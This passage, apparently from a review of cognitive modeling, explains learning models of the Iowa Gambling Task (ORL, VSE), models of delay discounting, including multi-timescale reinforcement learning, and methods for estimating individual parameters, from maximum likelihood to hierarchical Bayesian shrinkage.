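A′ is the punishment rate after a win and the reward rate after a loss, since a win on one deck counts as evidence against the others. After a loss, the player in effect assumes that the other decks are probably better, without having drawn from them.

The perseverance PS is 1/(1 + K) for the deck the player has just chosen, and PS(t)/(1 + K) for each of the others. Unlike P in the VPP model, it does not build up over a run of draws from one deck, and it ignores whether the player won. The three numbers add up to a single value,

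V = EV + βF·EF + βP·PS,

which goes into a softmax rule with choice consistency fixed at 1. Despite their letters, βF and βP are weights on win frequency and perseverance, and neither is a choice consistency.

To see how the update handles the large loss on deck B, suppose a player's first nine cards all come from that deck in the original order, which puts the loss on the ninth card. Payoffs are in units of $100, so that card's net outcome is −11.5. Let A_rew be 0.2, A_pun 0.1, K 1, βF 2 and βP 1, with all values starting at zero.

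| | After eight wins | After the large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of deck B | 0.83 | −0.40 |
| Win frequency of deck B | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Perseverance of deck B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total value of deck B | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| Win frequency of each other deck | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Total value of each other deck | −0.38 | −0.17 |
| Chance of choosing deck B next | 91% | 62% |

The loss correctly lowers deck B's expected value below zero. But after eight wins, one loss hardly reduces the win frequency, so the player still prefers deck B. If the player then takes a card from deck D and wins $50, the total value of deck B falls to 0.95 and that of deck D rises to 0.86, and the chances of choosing them are 39 and 36 per cent. Deck B's value falls partly because the win on deck D lowers the win frequency of every other deck.

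A player with A_pun at 0.3 and otherwise the same values goes from a 93 per cent chance of choosing deck B to a 7 per cent chance. The reversal the model is meant to explain therefore depends heavily on the punishment learning rate.

Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues give the update for the other decks without swapping the two rates. In the first example, their version puts the chance of choosing deck B after the loss at 68 per cent instead of 62. The difference is small for one card, but the update applies to three decks on every trial, so researchers should check which version their software uses.

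The five free parameters should respond to different features of the data:

- A_pun should be high for a player who drops a deck sharply after a net loss.
- A_rew should be high for a player whose interest in a deck climbs quickly after a few wins.
- βF should be high for a player who takes many cards from B and D, the decks with rare losses, and negative for one who avoids decks that win often.
- βP should be positive for a player who repeats choices whatever the outcome, and negative for one who keeps switching.
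- K should be high if only the last draw or so affects the next choice, and low if the influence of earlier draws lasts.

A preference for deck B can come from either βF or the learning rates, but the two produce different patterns of choice. Nine cards in ten win on both B and D, so a high βF raises both decks equally, and D stays ahead because it earns money. A punishment rate below about half the reward rate raises deck B above deck D. If the cards come in random order and the two rates are equal, expected value settles on average at −0.25 for deck B and 0.25 for deck D, their true results per card. With A_rew at 0.2 and A_pun at 0.05, the averages are 0.66 and 0.43. The difference between the two rates therefore has much of the effect that loss aversion has in the PVL models.

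Because choice consistency is fixed, a player who chooses at random can fit the model only if both learning rates and both weights are close to zero, so a low learning rate may reflect inattention. The unit of money also matters more than in other models, because EV has no weight of its own. hBayesDM's *igt_orl*, the standard software for fitting ORL, divides payoffs by 100 by default. Leaving them in dollars would make expected value count a hundred times as much relative to win frequency and perseverance. The same software gives K a range of 0 to 5, but this is the range of an exponent K′. The decay itself is 3^K′ − 1, which ranges from 0 to 242. At K = 0 perseverance never fades, so all four decks have the same perseverance value once the player has tried each of them, and βP no longer affects choice.

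Ligneul finds ORL implausible because it implies that people never combine how much a deck pays and how often it pays into one expectation. This objection seems too strong, because ORL's expected value (EV) is a running average of net outcomes, which already reflects both. ORL adds a separate preference for frequent wins.

Clinical researchers have been drawn mainly to the separate learning rates. *Alcohol intoxication and negative mood similarly affect reward learning* uses them to show that both states affect learning from rewards but not from punishments. *Associations Between Steep Delay Discounting and Punishment Learning* adapts the model to a version of the task in which the computer offers a deck and the person plays or passes. The player no longer chooses among decks, so a general bias toward playing replaces perseverance.

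The choice of model also affects how researchers interpret a result. In *Differences in Learning and Persistency Characterizing Behavior in Chronic Pain*, Zhang, Vashisht and colleagues (2022) fitted both VPP and ORL to the choices of 20 people with chronic pain and 25 controls, who played online. Under VPP, the people with pain had a higher learning rate. Under ORL, they persisted less and had a wider gap between the reward and punishment learning rates, which Zhang and colleagues interpreted as greater sensitivity to reward. The two accounts are compatible, but the groups were too small to establish either.

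### Going round the decks: Value plus Sequential Exploration

Neither VPP nor ORL has a term meant for directed exploration, in which a person picks a deck to learn about it. In most models, exploration is only random and comes from the softmax rule.

Ligneul looked for directed exploration in the 100-card games of 504 healthy people. He split each game into 25 groups of four consecutive cards and counted the groups in which the player had drawn once from every deck. This happened in 1,400 of the 12,600 groups, or 11.1 per cent. A player choosing each deck with equal probability would do it 4!/4⁴ of the time, or 9.38 per cent. Ligneul also shuffled the order of each person's choices 5,000 times, which keeps the number of cards taken from each deck but breaks up any sequence. Only 6.0 per cent of the shuffled groups included all four decks, because most people favor some decks.

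The comparison with 9.38 per cent is stricter than the one with shuffled choices. Shuffling mixes early choices, when people sample widely, with later ones, when they have settled on favorites, so changing preferences could explain part of the gap between 6.0 and 11.1 per cent. But 9.38 per cent is the highest rate possible if a player draws each card independently, with the same preferences throughout a group of four, because any preference for one deck over another lowers the rate. The excess over 9.38 per cent is small, but it is strong evidence that players were avoiding the decks they had just used. Most of the excess came from the first 20 to 30 cards.

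Ligneul's Value plus Sequential Exploration (VSE) model gives each deck an exploitation weight for what it has paid and an exploration weight for how long ago the player last drew from it. The value of a card is

v(t) = win(t)^θ − loss(t)^θ,

the utility of PVL2 without loss aversion. The exploitation weight then follows the decay rule, with Δ as the retention rate.

The exploration weight takes no account of money:

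Explore(t+1) = 0 for the chosen deck,

Explore(t+1) = Explore(t) + α·[φ − Explore(t)] for the other three.

The exploration weights start at 1 because the player has not tried any deck yet. The softmax rule takes the sum of each deck's two weights, multiplied by a choice consistency of 3^c − 1.

This model has five free parameters. Its α is a learning rate, and the exponent that earlier models call α is θ. Outcome sensitivity θ lies between 0 and 1 and should reflect whether the player prefers decks with rare losses or decks that earn money. At θ = 1 the player values the decks by their cash results, but below about 0.7 deck B becomes the most attractive. The retention rate Δ reflects how far back payoffs matter, and c reflects how closely choices follow the combined weights. The exploration bonus φ is positive for a player drawn to decks they haven't visited for a while, and negative for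 one who prefers familiar decks. The learning rate α sets how quickly a deck regains its appeal after a visit.

Even without a loss aversion parameter, raising θ makes a player avoid the decks with big losses, because the penalties in the IGT are much larger than the wins. Ligneul tested a version with a loss aversion parameter and found no improvement in fit.

Suppose φ is 2, α is 0.5, and the player has just drawn from A, B, C and D in that order. The exploration weights are then 1.75 for A, 1.5 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, which favours A on the next draw and B on the one after. If payoffs had no influence and choice consistency were high, the player would keep drawing in the same order for the rest of the game.

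VSE's exploration term is the same mechanism as perseverance in ORL, with the sign reversed. With K set to 1 and βP to −4 in ORL, the same four draws contribute −0.25 for A, −0.5 for B, −1 for C and −2 for D. Each figure is 2 lower than its counterpart in VSE, so the two terms affect choices in the same way, because the softmax rule depends only on differences between decks. In general, the terms match when 1/(1 + K) equals 1 − α and βP equals −φ(1 + K) times VSE's choice consistency. A player with a negative βP in ORL is therefore a sequential explorer in VSE, whether they are looking for information or just like variety. The terms differ only at the start of the game, when VSE gives unvisited decks a weight of 1. The models differ mainly in how they treat money.

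Across the 504 players, φ was above zero on average and correlated at 0.76 with how often a person showed the four-deck pattern. Ligneul estimated φ from the same choices, so the correlation shows that φ tracks the pattern but not why people produce it. VSE also underpredicted the pattern. Players produced it 5,247 times, counting overlapping runs of four cards, while VSE predicted 1,993 cases and VPP, the next best of the six models he compared, predicted 1,389.

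Ligneul also compared 63 older and 90 younger adults in the same data. Earlier work with other tasks had found that directed exploration declines with age, so he expected a lower φ in the older group. The mean φ was 0.54 in the older group and 0.94 in the younger group, with a spread of more than 2 in both, and the difference was only just significant. The direct count gave a clearer result, with the pattern appearing in 10.5 per cent of the older players' runs and 16.5 per cent of the younger players'.

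## Models of choice between sooner and later rewards

Models of delay discounting need no learning step. Most give each option a value and pass the two values to the softmax rule, but they differ in how they calculate the value. A useful test case for comparing them is the choice described earlier between $55 today and $75 in 61 days. In that example, a person with a discount rate k of 0.01 and a choice consistency β of 0.1 waited about 30 per cent of the time.

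### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

The oldest model is exponential discounting, which the economist Paul Samuelson put forward in 1937:

V = A·exp(−kD)

Under exponential discounting with k = 0.01 per day, a reward loses about 1 per cent of its remaining value with each day of delay, however long the delay already is. Under the hyperbolic formula, V = A / (1 + kD), the daily loss is k/(1 + kD) of the remaining value. With the same k, this loss starts at 1 per cent and falls to 0.5 per cent after 100 days and 0.25 per cent after 300.

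This difference matters when a researcher adds the same wait to both options. Under exponential discounting, the ratio of the two values is

V_later / V_sooner = (A_later / A_sooner)·exp(−k·(D_later − D_sooner)).

Only the gap between the two dates appears in the formula. Moving both dates back by six months leaves the ratio unchanged, so the person still values the same option more. The hyperbolic ratio is

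V_later / V_sooner = (A_later / A_sooner)·(1 + kD_sooner) / (1 + kD_later).

As both delays grow, the last factor approaches 1, so the ratio approaches A_later / A_sooner, which is greater than 1. A person who prefers the smaller sum today will therefore prefer the larger one once enough time is added to both delays. For the person in the example, 68 days is enough, and the table adds 180.

| | $55 today or $75 in 61 days | $55 in 180 days or $75 in 241 days |
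|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic values (k = 0.01) | $55.00 and $46.58 | $19.64 and $21.99 |
| Chance of choosing the $75 | 30% | 56% |
| Exponential values (k = 0.01) | $55.00 and $40.75 | $9.09 and $6.74 |
| Chance of choosing the $75 | 19% | 44% |

The exponential discounter also becomes more likely to choose the $75, although they value the $55 more both times. Delay shrinks both values and the gap between them, and softmax choices are nearly random when the gap is small. A group of noisy exponential discounters can therefore look more patient about distant rewards. But none of them would switch to choosing the larger reward more than half the time, so a clear reversal is much better evidence against the exponential model than a shift in the percentages.

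Such reversals are common when people answer both questions in one sitting. Ballard and colleagues give the example of taking $100 today over $120 in a year, but $120 in two years over $100 in one year. Researchers call this the common difference effect.

Taken literally, the hyperbolic model also predicts that someone who plans to wait for a larger reward will give in once the smaller one is close. Story, Vlaev and colleagues found mixed evidence for this in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (2014). In an early experiment by Ainslie and Haendel, people chose on a Monday between a smaller sum that Friday and a larger one the next Monday, and chose again on the Friday. The most common pattern was to plan to wait and then take the smaller sum. A later study with a similar design found the opposite. In another study, which ran for several weeks with real money, people did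 not switch toward the smaller sum significantly more often than away from it, even though their answers in a single session looked hyperbolic.

Story and colleagues suggest that many broken plans come from a change in the person's state. In one study they describe, women preferred to avoid spinal anesthesia about a month before labor, but often changed their minds once they were in pain. The evidence therefore better supports a hyperbolic curve as a description of questionnaire answers than as an explanation of why people abandon their plans.

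A discount rate that falls with delay can be reasonable. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on a 1998 argument by Peter Sozou that treats discounting as a response to the risk that the reward never arrives. If the risk is a known constant λ per day, the chance that the reward is still available after D days is exp(−λD), which is exponential discounting. If the person doesn't know λ and gives each possible value the probability density (1/k)·exp(−λ/k), averaging over those values gives exactly 1/(1 + kD), where k is the average risk the person expects. The daily rate falls because a reward that is still available after a year probably had a low risk of being lost.

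*The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (2025) derives a similar curve in a different way. An agent that maximizes its reward per unit of time, counting what it could have earned elsewhere, discounts hyperbolically and reverses its preferences as both delays grow.

### What an extra parameter does

The hyperbolic model has one parameter for the discount curve, so how much a person values a reward a month away determines how much they value one a year away. Several models let these two values vary more independently. The parameter values for each formula in the table make $100 in 30 days worth $70, as in the titration example.

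| Model | Value today | Parameters used | 7 days | 30 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | A·exp(−kD) | k = 0.0119 | $92 | $70 | $12 | $1 |
| Hyperbolic | A / (1 + kD) | k = 0.0143 | $91 | $70 | $28 | $16 |
| Myerson and Green | A / (1 + kD)^s | k = 0.0347, s = 0.5 | $90 | $70 | $37 | $27 |
| Constant sensitivity | A·exp(−(kD)^s) | k = 0.0042, s = 0.5 | $84 | $70 | $42 | $29 |
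| Rachlin | A / (1 + kD^s) | k = 0.0782, s = 0.5 | $83 | $70 | $49 | $40 |
| Double exponential | A·[m·exp(−k₁D) + (1 − m)·exp(−k₂D)] | m = 0.3, k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.0007 | $85 | $70 | $62 | $54 |

In the Rachlin and constant-sensitivity models, s controls how perceived time grows with delay. When s is below 1, the step from one year to two feels shorter than the step from now to one year. This is enough to produce the common difference effect even in the constant-sensitivity model, which is exponential in perceived time. In the Myerson and Green model, s is an exponent on the whole denominator and has a similar effect. At s = 1, the constant-sensitivity model reduces to the exponential model, and the other two reduce to the hyperbolic model.

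Ahn and colleagues describe the extremes of the constant-sensitivity model. When s is near 0, the person distinguishes only between now and later, and by the formula any delayed reward is worth about 37 per cent of its amount. When s is well above 1, the person values all rewards within an extended present almost equally and rewards beyond it at practically nothing.

The double exponential has three parameters and mixes a fast and a slow discount rate, which some researchers have linked to an impatient and a patient system in the brain. In the table, the fast part has almost vanished after 30 days, and the slow part hardly declines over the rest of the year. Economists often use a simpler related model, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which any delayed reward loses a fixed share of its value once and the remaining value declines exponentially with delay.

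The extra parameter can also change the meaning of k. In Rachlin's formula, k has units of 1/days^s, so two people with different values of s have discount rates in different units. Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models*, use a corrected form with (kD)^s in the denominator. The Rachlin curve in the table has a k of 0.0782 in the original form and 0.0061 in the corrected one, although both describe identical behavior. In the corrected form, 1/k is always the delay at which a reward has lost half its value, here 163 days. The name "hyperboloid model" is also ambiguous, since Kvam and colleagues use it for the corrected Rachlin formula and Ballard and colleagues use it for the Myerson and Green formula.

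### The magnitude effect

People usually discount large sums less steeply than small ones, which researchers call the magnitude effect. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* reports an experiment in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need in a year to give up a sum now. They discounted $60 by 39 per cent, $350 by 34 per cent and $4,000 by 29 per cent. The effect also appears with medical treatments, vacations and restaurant tips, but researchers have not observed it in animals such as rats.

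None of the discounting formulas so far can produce the magnitude effect. Each one multiplies the amount by a factor that depends only on delay, so multiplying both amounts by ten multiplies both values by ten and leaves their order unchanged. But the softmax rule depends on the difference between the values, which also grows tenfold. For the hyperbolic discounter in the example, $55 today is worth $8.40 more than $75 in 61 days. With $550 and $750 the difference is $84, and with the same β the chance of waiting falls from 30 per cent to about 1 in 4,500. The model predicts that this person becomes less patient with larger sums, while real people tend to become more patient. For someone who already prefers to wait, larger sums raise the predicted chance of waiting, which can look like a magnitude effect.

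One workaround is to estimate a separate k for each size of reward, as the scoring of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire does. This describes the effect without explaining it. *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* (2014) instead changes the formula to

V = (A − aD) / (1 + D/T),

where a is the average rate of reward the person has been getting and T is how far back they look to estimate it. The term aD is what the person could expect to earn while waiting. Because it does not depend on A, it takes a larger share of a small reward than of a large one.

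The additive utility model, which Peter Killeen proposed, applies the same idea to the whole of discounting:

V = A^u − c·D^v

The exponents u and v determine how the person perceives money and time, and c determines how much waiting reduces a reward's value. If u = v = 0.5 and c = 0.2, going from $55 to $75 adds 1.24 units of value and waiting 61 days subtracts 1.56, so the person takes the $55. Going from $550 to $750 adds 3.93 units, more than the 1.56 lost by waiting, so the person waits. Oddly, these parameters also give $1 in 61 days a negative value, which, read literally, means the person would rather get nothing.

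### Comparing amounts with amounts and delays with delays

In the additive model, the penalty for waiting doesn't depend on the amount, so comparing two options means weighing a difference in money against a difference in time. Attribute-wise models assume that people compare these differences directly, without working out what either option is worth. Eye-tracking studies offer some support, since many participants look back and forth between the two amounts or the two delays.

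The direct difference model, as Kvam and colleagues give it, subtracts a weighted difference in delay from a weighted difference in money:

d = w·(A_later^u − A_sooner^u) − (1 − w)·(D_later^v − D_sooner^v).

The weight w is the share of attention that goes to money. If c = (1 − w)/w, this is the additive utility difference multiplied by w. What sets the two models apart is the source of randomness. The additive model, as Ballard and colleagues fit it, uses the softmax rule with a separate choice consistency. In the direct difference model, the randomness comes from the options themselves through the standard deviation

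σ = √[w·(A_later^u − A_sooner^u)² + (1 − w)·(D_later^v − D_sooner^v)² − d²],

and the chance of waiting is the standard normal probability of a value below d/σ. This σ is what one would get if the person's attention jumped between the two attributes, landing on money with probability w and on delay otherwise. Choices are therefore noisiest when a big gain in money comes with a long extra wait.

The proportional difference model divides the difference in money by the larger amount and the difference in delay by the longer delay. The model predicts that a person will wait if the proportional gain in money exceeds the proportional increase in delay by some threshold. In a choice between $55 today and $75 in 61 days, the gain in money is 20/75, or 27 per cent, and the increase in delay is 61/61, or 100 per cent. The sooner option in the Monetary Choice Questionnaire is always immediate, so the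 increase in delay is always 100 per cent and the length of the wait does not affect the model's predictions.

*Money Earlier or Later?* and its manuscript version, *Heuristics Explain Intertemporal Choice* (2015), present the intertemporal choice heuristic (ITCH) model, which uses both kinds of difference:

P(later) = L[b₀ + b₁·(difference in amount) + b₂·(relative difference in amount) + b₃·(difference in delay) + b₄·(relative difference in delay)].

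L is the S-shaped logistic function that the softmax rule reduces to for two options, and each relative difference is the difference between two figures divided by their average. The constant b₀ is a general leaning toward one option. The model was motivated by findings that neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting explains well. For example, people's choices depend on whether a question gives a delay or a calendar date, and on whether it asks them to postpone a reward or speed one up. *Money Earlier or Later?* reports that weighted combinations of this kind predicted unseen choices better than exponential and hyperbolic discounting.

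The trade-off model of Marc Scholten and Daniel Read takes the logarithms of amounts and delays and weighs the difference in money, Q_A, against the difference in time, Q_D. In its simplest form, the chance of choosing the later reward is Q_A / (Q_A + Q_D). Two further parameters account for interval effects, which none of the other models discussed by Ballard and colleagues captures. People often discount less over a whole year than over its twelve months added together, and over short intervals they sometimes discount more over the whole than over its parts. The first parameter shrinks large differences in time, and the second shrinks small ones.

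The following table gives the chance of waiting in three versions of the same choice. The parameter values are illustrative, and the two interval parameters have no effect in the trade-off row.

| Model | Parameters used | $55 today or $75 in 61 days | $550 today or $750 in 61 days | $55 in 180 days or $75 in 241 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | k = 0.01, β = 0.1 | 19% | under 0.01% | 44% |
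| Hyperbolic | k = 0.01, β = 0.1 | 30% | 0.02% | 56% |
| Additive utility | u = v = 0.5, c = 0.2, β = 1 | 42% | 91% | 69% |
| Direct difference | u = v = 0.5, w = 5/6 | 47% | 67% | 71% |
| Proportional difference | threshold −0.7, consistency 2 | 47% | 47% | 92% |
| ITCH | b₀ to b₄ = 0, 0.02, 4, −0.01, −0.7 | 41% | 96% | 69% |
| Trade-off | log curvature 0.05, weight on time 0.2 | 46% | 52% | 82% |

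The additive, direct difference, ITCH and trade-off models produce both the magnitude effect and the reversal. The proportional difference model produces the reversal but not the magnitude effect, because multiplying both amounts by ten doesn't change the proportional difference between them.

The wording of a question can change the magnitude effect, which supports the idea that people compare attributes. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* (2022) found that the effect weakened for both gains and losses when the question emphasized the relative difference between the two sums. A formula that discounts each amount separately cannot represent this influence. But participants named a matching sum instead of choosing between two options, so the evidence for choice tasks is indirect.

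### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the theory behind the delta rule, also has a discount parameter. The learner tries to maximize the return, a sum of future rewards in which a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting with the delay counted in steps, since γⁿ = exp(−kn) when γ = exp(−k).

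A patient person has a high γ and a low k. Both values also depend on the length of a time step. A discount rate of 0.01 per day corresponds to a γ of 0.990 if a step is a day and 0.932 if it is a week. Researchers often convert γ into an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is about 100 days for a daily γ of 0.990. A hyperbolic discounter has no single γ because the factor for each additional day rises with delay. At k = 0.01 per day, this factor is 0.990 for the first day and 0.995 after 100 days.

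In the standard learning rule, γ appears inside the prediction error:

V(s) ← V(s) + η·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here η is the learning rate, r is the reward, s is the situation the learner was in, and s′ is the one that follows. In a maze, the term γ·V(s′) is essential because a step without any reward can lead somewhere good. Models of the Iowa Gambling Task (IGT) leave it out. They treat the task as a single situation, with the same four decks after every card, so the value of what comes next is the same whichever deck the player picks. Adding the same number to the values of all four decks would not change the softmax probabilities, so the choices contain no information about γ. Treating the task as a single situation is a simplification, because a deck with a fixed order of cards changes as the player draws from it. Without γ, these models also have no parameter for the short-sightedness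 that Bechara, Tranel and Damasio saw in their patients.

The discounting task gives no feedback, so the rule has no reward r, and every value of η predicts the same 27 answers.

Story and colleagues use reinforcement learning to explain how preferences can reverse without hyperbolic discounting. They imagine a dieter who values health when planning ahead, but who has also learned from repeated rewards that eating biscuits is good. This learned value is tied to the sight of the biscuit tin, so it doesn't affect decisions made elsewhere. Away from the tin, the dieter may be indifferent between eating and abstaining, but in front of it the habit makes eating more attractive, and they eat. This happens even if the planning system and the habit system both discount exponentially with the same γ.

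### Hyperbolic discounting from many discount factors

Hyperbolic values are hard to learn step by step. At k = 0.1, a reward ten steps away should be worth half its amount, but a learner that applies the one-step discount, 1/1.1, ten times values it at 0.39 of the amount. Exponential discounting doesn't have this problem, because applying γ ten times gives γ¹⁰, the correct discount for a ten-step delay.

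Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, got around the problem with a group of learners, each with its own γ, that jointly decide what to do. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average discount for a reward n steps away is

∫₀¹ γⁿ dγ = 1/(1 + n),

which is a hyperbola with k = 1. The short-sighted learners produce the steep early drop, and the far-sighted ones keep some value alive at long delays. With a finite group the match is only approximate. Ten learners with γ at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 value a $100 reward five steps away at $16.50, against $16.70 on the true hyperbola. At 50 steps they value it at $0.80 instead of $2.00, because only the most patient learner still counts.

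Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested the idea on a simulated choice between two delayed rewards, adjusting one delay until the group chose both equally often. When the other delay grows by one second, an exponential discounter needs one extra second on the adjusted delay to keep the choices equal, while a hyperbolic discounter needs a number of seconds equal to the ratio of the two rewards. The simulated group followed the hyperbolic pattern.

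Fedus and colleagues extended the method to any k by giving each learner a weight of (1/k)·γ^(1/k − 1). They tested it in a simple environment where longer paths led to larger rewards but a hidden risk, drawn anew each time, could end the trip. The weighted learners estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. Their hyperbolic agent also beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 Atari games. However, an agent that learned with many discount factors but acted on only one did about as well, so the benefit on Atari came from learning over several horizons, and the hyperbolic shape contributed little.

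Later work has let the weights change with the task. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026), a network learns how much to rely on each discount factor as a simulated agent moves between three grid-world tasks. Collecting scattered items favored horizons of 16 to 32 steps, while a task with a distant, time-limited prize favored 128. The agent always learned to reach the prize, although in about half of the runs the network relied mostly on discount factors that did poorly on their own. If people adapt similarly, k would depend on the situation as well as the person.

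Some evidence suggests that brains contain learners of this kind. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded dopamine neurons in mice and found that different neurons discount at different rates. Individual neurons' discount factors were correlated across two tasks. Smells signalled how long the mice would wait for water, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds, and an exponential fitted individual neurons' responses better than a hyperbola did. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found a similar spread in rats, with longer horizons in the lower part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, than in the upper part. The animals learned these delays through repeated experience, so the findings are only indirect evidence about how people answer a one-off question about money months away.

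## Estimating one person's parameters from their choices

A model of either task turns parameter values into choice probabilities. Estimation works in the opposite direction, from a person's choices to the parameter values that best account for them. The likelihood measures how well a set of values does this. It is the probability that the model, with those values, would produce exactly the choices the person made.

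### The likelihood of three choices

Suppose a person answers three items from the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. They choose $55 today over $75 in 61 days, $25 in 19 days over $14 today, and $85 in 7 days over $31 today. The table gives the probability of each answer under the hyperbolic model, with choice consistency β fixed at 0.1.

| Answer | Probability if k = 0.01 | Probability if k = 0.1 |
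|---|---|---|
| Takes the $55 today | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Waits for the $25 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Waits for the $85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| All three (the product) | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The lower discount rate fits the answers better because a k of 0.1, though it predicts the first answer almost perfectly, makes the choice to wait for $25 unlikely. The likelihood is highest, at 0.53, when k is about 0.02. This is the probability of the answers given that k, not the probability that the person's k is 0.02.

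For the IGT, the likelihood is a product of about 100 probabilities, one for each choice, each calculated from the cards the player had seen up to that point. If every choice has a probability of one in four, the product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Wilson and Collins (2019) warn in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* that computers can round such products to zero, so researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The parameter values that maximize this sum, the log-likelihood, also maximize the product.

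Titration tasks often leave the researcher with indifference points. *Associations Between Steep Delay Discounting and Punishment Learning* fits these directly by rearranging the hyperbolic formula into a straight line:

log[(1 − V) / V] = log k + log D + noise,

where V is the indifference point as a share of the later reward. If $100 in 30 days is worth $70, the left side is −0.85 and log 30 is 3.40, so log k is −4.25 and k is 0.014, as before. The noise term then measures how far a person's indifference points scatter around the curve.

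### Maximum likelihood and where it fails

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameter values that make the person's choices most probable. With one or two parameters, a computer can try every combination on a fine grid. With more, it starts from one combination and adjusts the values to raise the likelihood until no small change improves the fit.

In the example, β was fixed at 0.1. The three answers are not enough to estimate it as well, because any k between 0.006 and 0.041 fits all of them without a mistake. At k = 0.02, the likelihood rises from 0.53 at β = 0.1 to 0.98 at β = 1, and it keeps approaching 1 as β grows. The estimate of β is therefore whatever upper limit the researcher set. The same happens to k when someone takes the immediate money on all 27 items, so estimates at the edge of the allowed range reflect the limit more than the person's choices.

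Someone who picks decks at random is just as difficult to fit. The best-fitting choice consistency is close to zero, so the deck values have almost no influence on the predictions. Every learning rate then fits about equally well, and the search returns an arbitrary one.

A likelihood can also have several peaks, and an uphill search may stop on a low one. Wilson and Collins show this for a learning model with only two parameters. They recommend starting the search from many random points, keeping the best result, and adding starting points until that result stops improving.

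Even when the search succeeds, an estimate from 27 answers or 100 cards is noisy. The researcher could instead estimate one set of values from everyone's pooled data, but Ahn and colleagues point out that this discards the differences between people, which are often the reason for fitting the model.

### Prior and posterior

Bayesian estimation adds information from outside the person's choices. The prior is a probability distribution over parameter values before seeing the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data:

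posterior ∝ likelihood × prior.

Suppose that only the two discount rates in the table are possible and that, based on earlier studies, 0.1 is twice as probable as 0.01. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.46 × 1/3 = 0.15 for k = 0.01 and 0.32 × 2/3 = 0.21 for k = 0.1. After rescaling, 0.1 has a posterior probability of 58 per cent despite its lower likelihood, because three answers are too little evidence to outweigh the prior. If the person answered nine such sets of three in the same way, the likelihood would be about 30 times higher for 0.01 than for 0.1, and the posterior probability of 0.01 would be 94 per cent.

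The posterior after one answer can serve as the prior for the next. Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020) use this to choose the next question in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*.

A researcher who wants a single number can report the posterior's mean or its peak, known as the maximum a posteriori estimate. A prior keeps that estimate away from the edge of the parameter's range unless the data provide good evidence for a value there. But Halpern and Gureckis (2026) note in *Getting blood from a stone* that a badly chosen prior can make the estimates worse.

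### Pulling estimates toward the group

Hierarchical Bayesian estimation treats each person's parameters as draws from a group distribution with an unknown mean and spread, and estimates the group distribution and the individual parameters together. The group distribution serves as the prior for each person, so the prior is estimated from everyone's choices.

The effect is easiest to see when both the group distribution and the errors are normal. Each person's estimate is then a weighted average,

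estimate = w × (own estimate) + (1 − w) × (group mean), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values in the group and σ is the standard error of the person's own estimate. Take a group whose log k has a mean of −4 (a k of 0.018) and a τ of 1. Two people each have an estimate of −1 (a k of 0.37) from their own answers alone. One answered erratically and has a σ of 2, so w is 0.2 and the estimate moves to −3.4, a k of 0.033. The other answered consistently and has a σ of 0.5, so w is 0.8 and the estimate moves only to −1.6, a k of 0.20. Statisticians call this pull toward the mean shrinkage.

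Shrinkage lowers the error on average because an extreme estimate from poor data is more often due to noise than to the person being extreme. The mean squared error falls from 4 to 0.8 for people with a σ of 2, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for people with a σ of 0.5. Ahn and colleagues describe a simulation of 30 IGT players in which hierarchical estimates of loss aversion were closer to the true values than separate maximum likelihood estimates were.

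Hierarchical estimation reduces the average error but increases it for people who really are extreme. If someone's true log k is −1 and σ is 2, the hierarchical estimates for that person average −3.4 and have a mean squared error of 5.9, compared with 4 without pooling. A longer test may therefore help a clinician assess one unusual patient more than a better prior would.

Shrunken estimates also vary less than the true values. In a group where every σ is 2, the estimates of log k have a standard deviation of 0.45, while the true values have a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher fits patients and controls as two separate groups and then runs a t-test on the individual estimates, the test is much too confident. The estimates within each group have moved toward that group's own mean, so the groups look far better separated than they are. It is safer to compare the posterior distributions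 of the two group means, which hBayesDM can do.

Adding people to a study improves the estimates for those already in it, because the group distribution becomes more precise. Halpern and Gureckis confirmed this in simulations, though the gains were modest. *Associations Between Steep Delay Discounting and Punishment Learning* reports a joint model of both tasks in 299 adults. In this model, the expected value of each IGT parameter depends on the person's discount rate, so their delay discounting choices also inform their IGT estimates.

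All of this assumes that one model describes everybody. *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies* instead lets different people follow different models, and estimates which model each person follows along with the parameters.

Shrinkage can also hide the fact that the choices do not determine a parameter. As σ grows, w falls toward zero and everyone's estimate approaches the group mean. A reader could mistake these nearly identical estimates for evidence that people are alike. When Kvam and colleagues fitted the corrected Rachlin model to real questionnaire answers, their hierarchical fit gave almost everyone the same time sensitivity, probably because the questionnaire provides little information about it.

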